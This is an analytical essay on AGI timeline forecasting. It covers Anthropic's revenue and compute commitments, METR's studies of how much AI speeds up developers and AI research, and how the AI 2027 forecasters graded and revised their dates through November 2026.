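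Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can set it up easily, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, senior managers have to explain the expense to the people below them, and somebody has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

The prospectus gives some evidence of how long such delays last. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 950 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year at the end of September 2025, and 11,900 according to its October 2026 filing. Amodei is right that adoption takes time, but at this speed the delay for a useful product is closer to months than years. It is hard to believe that the same businesses would wait five years, the longest delay he was willing to consider, to use a system that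 could do most office work. Fast sales now therefore make slow adoption a weaker explanation for any later shortfall in revenue.

Amodei's position on diffusion is narrower than the one Patel was attacking. He uses diffusion to explain why revenue might trail powerful AI. He can't also use it to claim that powerful AI has arrived unnoticed, because he said that "we would know it" if powerful AI existed, and that it clearly didn't yet.

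Amodei's own prediction still allows for a slowdown. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $118 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the wage bill Patel mentioned. If "trillions" means at least $2 trillion and only these two companies count, their revenue has to grow about two and a half times a year until the end of 2029. Anthropic's growth was well above that rate in the third quarter, and OpenAI's was well below it in October and November. If combined revenue stayed flat until the end of 2027, it would then have to grow more than fourfold in each of the next two years. Amodei could reasonably lengthen his timeline after such a flat year, though he hasn't said he would.

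### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

Patel also argued that if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within one to three years, he should want the biggest data centre he could get. Yet Amodei had been telling interviewers that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors about buying computing power.

Amodei replied that if Anthropic's annualized revenue, about $10 billion at the start of 2026, kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he would have to order computing power in advance. He imagined committing to buy $1 trillion of it a year for five years. If revenue then turned out to be only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

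The $800 billion example is too pessimistic. It leaves a gap of $200 billion a year, and Anthropic could have survived a year of that. At the end of September 2026, before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. His argument is much stronger if growth comes a year late, because revenue at the end of 2027 would then be $100 billion against costs of $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion, and the gap would still be $750 billion a year.

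How sure would he have to be before placing the order? In a simplified example from the same interview, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and makes a profit of $50 billion. At ten times the size, a company that has judged demand correctly makes $500 billion a year. If revenue is a year late and comes to $100 billion, it loses $900 billion. To break even on average, it needs a probability p of being right such that

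500 × p = 900 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 64%, before counting the extra harm of going bankrupt. Amodei gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and he thought the trillions might follow a year or two later. He can't have been anywhere near 64% sure of a trillion dollars by the end of 2027. His caution therefore follows from his own forecast, and Patel was wrong to see a conflict between them.

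But Patel also said, correctly, that the same caution would suit somebody who thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Such a person would refuse the trillion-dollar order even more firmly, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the refusal about which view Anthropic holds. Amodei said that the ten-year view was "just not my view", and then made his prediction about trillions before 2030. That prediction is much better evidence of which view he holds than his purchases are.

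Contracts signed since then haven't much changed this. By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that within a year of the end of September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year, or about 1.6 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic could probably pay this if its revenue merely doubled or tripled by 2030. Someone who expected AI to improve gradually until the late 2030s might therefore have signed the same contracts, although doing so would take some confidence, since Tully points out that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its largest computing deals.

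Anthropic can always order more, so these sums are a minimum and don't show that Amodei doubts his dates. He preferred to point to the industry as a whole. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, that the amount was tripling every year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. By his figures, the industry would be building about 300 gigawatts in 2029, costing $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which is about what Patel thought someone with short timelines should want. But Amodei said he was extrapolating in his head. Companies hadn't yet placed most of those orders, so the orders aren't evidence of what the companies believed in early 2026.

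Anthropic bought too little computing power. It ran short of reserved capacity in the third quarter, and the more expensive computing power it bought instead was the main reason its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Amodei had argued that a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. He had also told Patel that Anthropic's purchases wouldn't be enough for growth faster than tenfold a year, and Anthropic had grown faster than that until July.

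### Revenue in the AI Futures Project's model

In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project began using revenue in its forecasting model to estimate how much effective compute companies will need for an Automated Coder.

The revenue method uses a rule of thumb that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI ability. If a forecaster thinks a company with an Automated Coder would have $1 trillion in annual revenue, revenue has to grow almost 15-fold from $68 billion, which corresponds to a gain of about 17.5 points. The forecaster then works out how much additional effective compute would raise the index that far, and the model converts that amount into a date.

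This use of revenue is closer to a stated condition for changing one's mind than any of the three predictions. If revenue falls behind the index, more points remain before the target and the forecast date moves later, unless the forecaster changes the rule, the target or the weight she gives the method. The update's three forecasters each chose those weights by judgement.

The target is the hardest part to justify. A company could earn $1 trillion from customer service and office work while still needing its own engineers, or it could automate its coding and keep the model to itself for months. The rule also depends on prices and customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. Under the rule, that would mean a lead of about 3.5 points, though Anthropic may simply have sold more to businesses. Taken literally, the rule would also imply that OpenAI's models didn't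 improve in October and November.

The authors were encouraged that revenue gave a similar date to time horizons and coding uplift. Some of that agreement is built in, because the three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute required. All three then use the same model to predict when companies will reach that level, so if the model is wrong about how quickly effective compute will grow, all three dates will be wrong.

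## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

The shortest timelines assume that AI will speed up AI research, as in *AI 2027*, until years of progress take months. Some economic models give similar results, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Without this acceleration, improvements would come at the usual pace, and an AGI date of 2027 or 2028 would be hard to defend.

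Forecasts also depend heavily on the size of the early speed-ups. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming smaller speed-ups before full automation.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Four quantities often get mixed up:

- The share of code written by AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to gentic.news. This is the measure that Greenblatt rejects as a poor guide to useful output.
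- Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineering. At 2x, a day's coding takes half a day.
- Labor uplift, which covers everything a researcher does, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
- The speed-up of overall progress, which compares how fast models are improving with how fast they would improve if AI didn't help.

A large coding uplift can produce a small speed-up of overall progress. Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast for a researcher who used to spend half her time on it, and doesn't help with the other half. If she does exactly the same work as before, an eight-hour day shrinks to 4.4 hours, so her labor uplift is only 1.8x. She can gain more by writing extra code now that it is cheap. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a standard economic model for this:

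labor uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

Ten times as much code gives her 10^0.5, or about 3.2x.

She also needs chips to run experiments, and AI hasn't increased her supply. Kwa cites Greenblatt's estimate that, if computing power stays the same, research speeds up by the labor uplift to the power of 0.55, so a 3.2x uplift makes research 1.9 times as fast. By Aschenbrenner's count, research on algorithms supplies only about half of the growth in effective compute, and more hardware supplies the rest. If algorithmic research goes 1.9 times as fast and hardware growth doesn't change, overall progress speeds up by about 1.4x. With a labor uplift of 1.8x, it speeds up by only 1.2x.

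### The 2025 trial

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to measure how AI affected developers' coding speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task, so they could not reserve the easier tasks for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

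Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a coding uplift of about 0.84x. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster. That error of about 40 percentage points may matter more than the slowdown, because much of the later evidence about uplift comes from people's own estimates.

Kokotajlo took the result as evidence against short timelines. He called the work very important and said it had lengthened his timelines "somewhat", but didn't say by how much. Others suspected that the developers hadn't yet learned to use the tools well. METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

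No prominent advocate of short timelines appears to have said beforehand that such a result would change his mind. The condition Kokotajlo gave that spring was about time horizons, and Greenblatt didn't set his thresholds for engineers' speed until November 2025, after the trial. METR had asked people to predict the result before announcing it, and even some who knew AI coding well got it wrong.

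"Somewhat" was probably about the right size of update. Sceptics hadn't generally expected a slowdown either, so the result was unlikely on both views. If it was 10% likely given a short timeline and 20% likely otherwise, a forecaster who gave short timelines a 50% chance should have dropped to 33%. It was also hard for AI to help in this setting, because the developers knew their projects extremely well. And a forecast that research would speed up in 2026 and 2027 didn't depend on much uplift in early 2025. The trial measured a low starting point, but not how fast uplift would grow from there.

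### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. They took the new developers 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

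METR doesn't trust these figures, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

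Leaving out a few tasks can hide most of the speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, a speedup of about 2x. If the developer doesn't submit the tenth task, METR measures a speedup of 1.05x.

Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting for one to finish, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than its estimates, but can't tell by how much. The bias will get worse as AI improves, because developers will refuse to do a growing share of their work without it. An advocate of short timelines can therefore fairly discount a low result from a trial of this design, but then needs to say which other measurement they would accept.

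### What people say about their own work

Surveys are easy to run and don't require anyone to give up AI. Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for jobs that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. These jobs add less value than other work that would take as long without AI.

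Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Anthropic's surveys of its staff show much faster growth. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. But the surveys were small. METR notes that fewer than 20 people answered those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the one for Claude Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small size, its coarse answer options and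 the way Anthropic had framed it.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth is still real unless the exaggeration has grown too. That argument holds if staff always overstate their gain by the same proportion, but not if they overstate it by a fixed amount. If we subtract the 40-point overstatement found in the 2025 trial, 1.25x becomes 0.85x and 4x becomes 3.6x. The improvement would still be large, but there would be no initial gain from which to calculate a doubling time.

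Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic said that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's formula gives a labor uplift of about 2.8x from that increase if they used to spend half their time coding. The estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other research work.

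Kwa's estimate depends much more on what the extra code is worth. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate drops to around 2x. Some of the code may also be barely useful. For example, METR's staff now build diagrams of a project's dependencies, which they wouldn't have made by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. By the arithmetic above, that would speed up overall progress by about 1.3x, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short of" a doubling due to AI.

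### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR studied Anthropic much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

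METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4 times. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration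 isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI. In the spring, after Mythos Preview scored far above the trend, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind, or used an unusual amount of computing power on one training run. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, though it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

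Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which gives some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway.

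If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling and estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, AI has to multiply researchers' labor by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about 10x because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

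The match is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error. If the true acceleration is the 1.4x that METR got with all companies' models, AI caused all of it, and algorithms account for half of progress, then algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That requires a labor uplift of only about 3.2x before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is not far above Kwa's estimate for the middle of the year.

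METR's estimate still surprised most of the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027.

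The forecasters hadn't said in advance what they would do if METR found a doubling. But they had published probabilities, so readers could see that the result was unlikely under their model and that a large revision was reasonable. If METR had found 1.1x, consistent forecasters would have lengthened their timelines only slightly, because they expected something close to that.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger for when AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the doubling mark. The trigger is more specific than most stated conditions, but it concerns safety precautions, and Anthropic hasn't said that staying below it would lengthen anyone's timeline.

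### A forecast from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model predicts when AI companies will reach the Automated Coder. It tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coding uplift stood at 2x, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

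log2(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Kokotajlo assumed that the gain doubles every five months, which gives a date of May 2028. He used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the project's estimate of one doubling every 3.5 months. At the project's rate, it would take 15 months and the date would be November 2027. The project based its estimate on Anthropic's surveys, after adjusting for Mythos Preview having arrived ahead of the long-term trend.

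The starting point matters as much as the doubling time. These dates all count from August 2026 and use the 20x target:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The target matters less, because using the 32x figure from the project's full model adds only about three and a half months at the five-month rate.

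The model has no stated condition for abandoning it, but one is easy to derive. With Kokotajlo's numbers, coding uplift should be 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November. If a good measurement found only 3x in June, the gain would be doubling every ten months, and the forecast for the Automated Coder would move to early 2030. If uplift was still 2x in June, it would have stopped growing when the model predicted two doublings of the gain, and a forecaster would have reason to drop the model.

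Uplift could also grow on schedule for a while and then level off. If people still have to do a tenth of the original coding work at their old speed, the whole job can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the rest. A 20x speedup requires cutting their share to a twentieth or less. Anthropic said in April that its acceleration came mostly in carrying out engineering rather than in research judgement, so a plateau between 5x and 10x would be stronger evidence against this forecast than one slow quarter.

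Self-reports have so far stayed close to the faster version of the model. They rose from 4x in April to the informal 12x in November, so the gain doubled about every 3.7 months, although the second figure may cover more than coding. A forecaster using uplift as a condition would do better to pick a measure that doesn't rely on staff opinion. METR has proposed shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks, and Kwa wants AI companies to measure code output by more than the number of lines. The forecaster also has to choose the measure before the result is in, because someone looking for a convenient number in 2026 could have found figures from 1.04x to 12x.

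## AI 2027 as a dated test, and how its authors changed their forecasts

Readers can't check a forecast of a single date until that date arrives. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to do better by "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions", so that others could judge years later who had been right. For every few months of the story, they give figures for measures such as benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of research at OpenBrain, an imaginary company that leads the race to AGI.

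In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, shorter scenario. In it he predicted step-by-step reasoning by language models, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. The team admits that he also got many things wrong.

### How the test works

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, treat the scenario as an extra way of forecasting AGI. They write down a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If events follow the trajectory but faster or slower, they estimate the pace of progress as a fraction of the scenario's pace and rescale the remaining timeline to match.

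The scenario itself can fail only at the check, and only if the team finds events "veering off in a different direction entirely", in the words of a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Any other result leads to a new set of dates. The method doesn't specify how many predictions must go wrong before events count as having veered off.

### The first grading, February 2026

By February 2026 the team could score 15 numerical predictions about 2025. OpenAI's valuation shows how the pace of real events can be compared with the scenario's. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so on this measure real events moved roughly a third as fast as the scenario.

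| Measure | In the scenario | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Largest training run | well beyond GPT-4.5's | probably not much beyond GPT-4.5's |
| Speed-up of AI software research | rising through the year | at year's end, about where the team had first thought it started |

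Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the paces within each category, then across categories, and got 58 to 66% depending on the kind of average. They summarized this as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, which would have better supported their dates. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the team didn't want that topic to dominate because they were much less sure how capable a model a given amount of computing power would produce.

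To convert a pace into dates, the team uses

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the old date ÷ pace)

In the scenario, AI companies fully automate coding around January 2027 and reach superintelligence around December 2027, 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these milestones would take 32 and 49 months, moving them to December 2027 and May 2029. At 84%, coding automation would come in May 2027, so the choice of average changes that date by seven months.

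Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted even the 65% dates, because they expected training computation and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Their adjusted dates ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Most of the story's descriptions had held up better than its numbers. As in the story, AI agents struggled to win everyday users in 2025 while coding agents began to change programmers' work. One clear error was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals, since the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

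*AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and its forecast of that speedup did far worse. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted. It objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. At 17% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario sets in January 2027 would happen in the summer of 2035. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and revenue does depend on customers finding AI useful.

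The 17% also makes the delay look worse than it is. Suppose the team first believed that AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.4 by the end of the year. If they later decide that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2, the speedup still grew by the 0.2 they predicted, but it has only just reached the scenario's starting value, so its measured pace is near zero. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate for early 2025 downward. The delay is real, but it reflects a late start more than slow growth, so stretching every later date by the same factor exaggerates it.

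### The second grading, August 2026

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the kind of average used. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used, the conversion puts the Automated Coder in the summer of 2027, and the full range of estimates gives dates from March to October.

Some of the rise came from changes in which predictions were scored. The team removed its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and its predictions for computing power in late 2025. It also skipped the prediction about China's largest AI company because it had too little data. Dropping old results is reasonable because they are weaker evidence of the current speed, but the new range doesn't cleanly measure how much progress had sped up since February.

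The mid-2026 chapter of AI 2027 was less accurate than the one before it. In it, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, which the team conceded had apparently not happened. AI 2027 also said that OpenBrain would by then be able to keep out major criminal hacker groups and malicious insiders. The team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security, since neither was secure against its own AI agents.

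The AI 2027 team's largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which didn't rise at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it. The team wondered whether they had picked a bad survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that their impression came from people who already care about AI, and that he trusted the survey more. One team member accepted that outsiders should trust the survey more. In the same exchange, he suggested leaving public attention out of the pace calculation, because AI doesn't improve faster when people notice it. The argument is sound, but it would have been more convincing before the result came in, because removing the worst score afterwards raises the average whatever the reason for removing it.

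In August, the grading led Kokotajlo to move his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier. He started with the date from the team's model and adjusted it because the 75% pace implied mid-2027. The scenario served mainly as a check on other methods.

### titotal's critique

AI 2027 drew on two statistical models of when AI would match the best human programmers. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of them. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether the agent can manage 15-second tasks or 15-hour tasks at the start. The starting horizon is the measurement that is supposed to drive the model, but with this curve it hardly affects the forecast.

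titotal also found that a graph the team had circulated on social media did not match what their model usually produced. The team agreed and apologized. They gave up one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, which concerned the gap between companies' internal models and their public ones. They also accepted that their forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, fitted badly with their forecast for time horizons. They held on to other choices, including a guess at the highest possible RE-Bench score, on the ground that a curve with a guessed ceiling was better than no curve.

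In April, the two models had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. After the corrections, the dates ranged from August 2027 to November 2029. That July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

The faulty graph later complicated the grading. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Someone who had saved the graph as a test in April 2025 would therefore have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, even though it was on pace with the model itself.

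An error in a model is a reason to trust its output less, but it doesn't necessarily mean AGI will arrive later. Lifland had already allowed for errors in April 2025, when one model gave him a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He forecast 2030 instead because he suspected the model had mistakes he couldn't see.

### The forecasts since 2024

The table gives medians, except in the last row, where both men thought the milestone would probably arrive during the year. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from the posts in which the AI Futures Project published each change. Newspapers are a poor guide to the forecasts. In January 2026, as the project complained, several attributed the dates on its website to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings. Some stories in autumn 2026 still gave a date of 2034, which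 the forecasters had replaced long before.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 | |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | work on the scenario's models |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: evidence; Lifland: corrected model and evidence |
| November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: evidence; Lifland: new model |
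| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | new model |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | evidence |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | new methods, some evidence |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | evidence |

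Kokotajlo's change of forecast from 2027 to 2028 shows how hard it can be to separate evidence from modelling. He credited the change to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. But he added that he probably found the argument convincing because events such as the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions.

Kokotajlo later moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, who had just concluded that 2025 had brought no very large jump. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of "around 2030". Nearly all of the lengthening in his timeline since publication had happened by then, a month before the new model came out.

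In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction and moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. They gave METR's new time horizons as the main reason, and also mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers' continued claims that automated research was close, because it would have counted against short timelines if nobody inside the companies believed it.

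Kokotajlo's forecast date was ten years away in November 2020 and is about two years away now, so the common complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away doesn't fit him. That November, he gave even odds that humanity would pass a point of no return by 2030, and every median he has recorded since then has fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030. His earlier estimates were much later, around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 at the start of 2020.

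Lifland's forecast moved earlier in larger steps, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. A commenter asked in August 2026 why the two men's forecasts had not converged as the dates approached, and which milestones would settle the difference. In his reply, Lifland admitted that the persistent gap was "somewhat concerning" but named no milestone.

### November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic closed most of the gap three months later. Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

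This was a large change for Lifland. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, according to a chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Those figures suggest roughly 20% by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher must do all of a project's coding and also plan and interpret the research, so his probability for that milestone can't have been higher. To go from 20% to more than 50%, he needed evidence at least four times as likely if the milestone was coming in 2027 as if it wasn't. In the same post, he wrote that he was glad he had pushed his 2025 forecast later than his model's output, and that 2030 looked more right.

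METR's finding, if accurate, was strong enough for this, because the 1.7x speed-up it implied had a probability under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the team then reconstructed the scenario's rough trend and found that it reaches 1.7x in about April 2027. The actual speed-up reached that level five months earlier, after 19 months instead of 24, which is 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

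So the part of the scenario that scored 17% in February was ahead of schedule in November. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one covers software research and the later one covers overall progress. But the swing is a reason not to convert any single measure into a date. A pace of 1.26 would have put full automation of coding in late summer 2026, and it didn't happen by then.

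The team's methods also gave different dates. Among runs of their model that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May gave a later date, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in the typical run that reaches 1.7x in November. A straight-line projection of research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research automated by AI gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028.

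The February date deserves the least weight. When an event with a probability under 4% occurs, either the world is on one of the model's fastest paths or the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure the model was sound, and thought a 1.7x reading was 4% likely if the model was sound and 20% likely if it wasn't. After seeing that reading, she should be only 64% sure. She can rely on the runs that pass the filter only if the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had missed and reached no strong conclusion. The research-taste projection, however, gives dates in 2027 without assuming any further acceleration.

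In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thought the forecast change was in the right direction but months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal speed for some time, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find.

In August, Kokotajlo had halved the coding speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, which was defensible after METR's 2025 trial. He was less careful in deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt on the growth rate, because colleagues who felt progress was slow could lower the most bullish member's forecast. Mowshowitz has a better case against this deference than against waiting for METR.

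### Objections to the record

Critics can fairly say that Lifland's forecast lengthened in 2025 largely for reasons that had little to do with AI. His median moved four years later between April and November, two of them because of a new forecasting model and the other two partly because of corrections to an old one. No one could have predicted these changes from that year's benchmarks. The criticism mostly does not apply to Kokotajlo, whose stated reasons were about slow progress.

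Correcting a mistake is a good reason to change a forecast, and the AI Futures Project published its corrections. But the new model's later dates came in significant part from assuming smaller early speed-ups in research, and METR's report contradicted that assumption. If METR is right, the old model was closer on this point, and the project lengthened its timelines partly by changing a number in the wrong direction.

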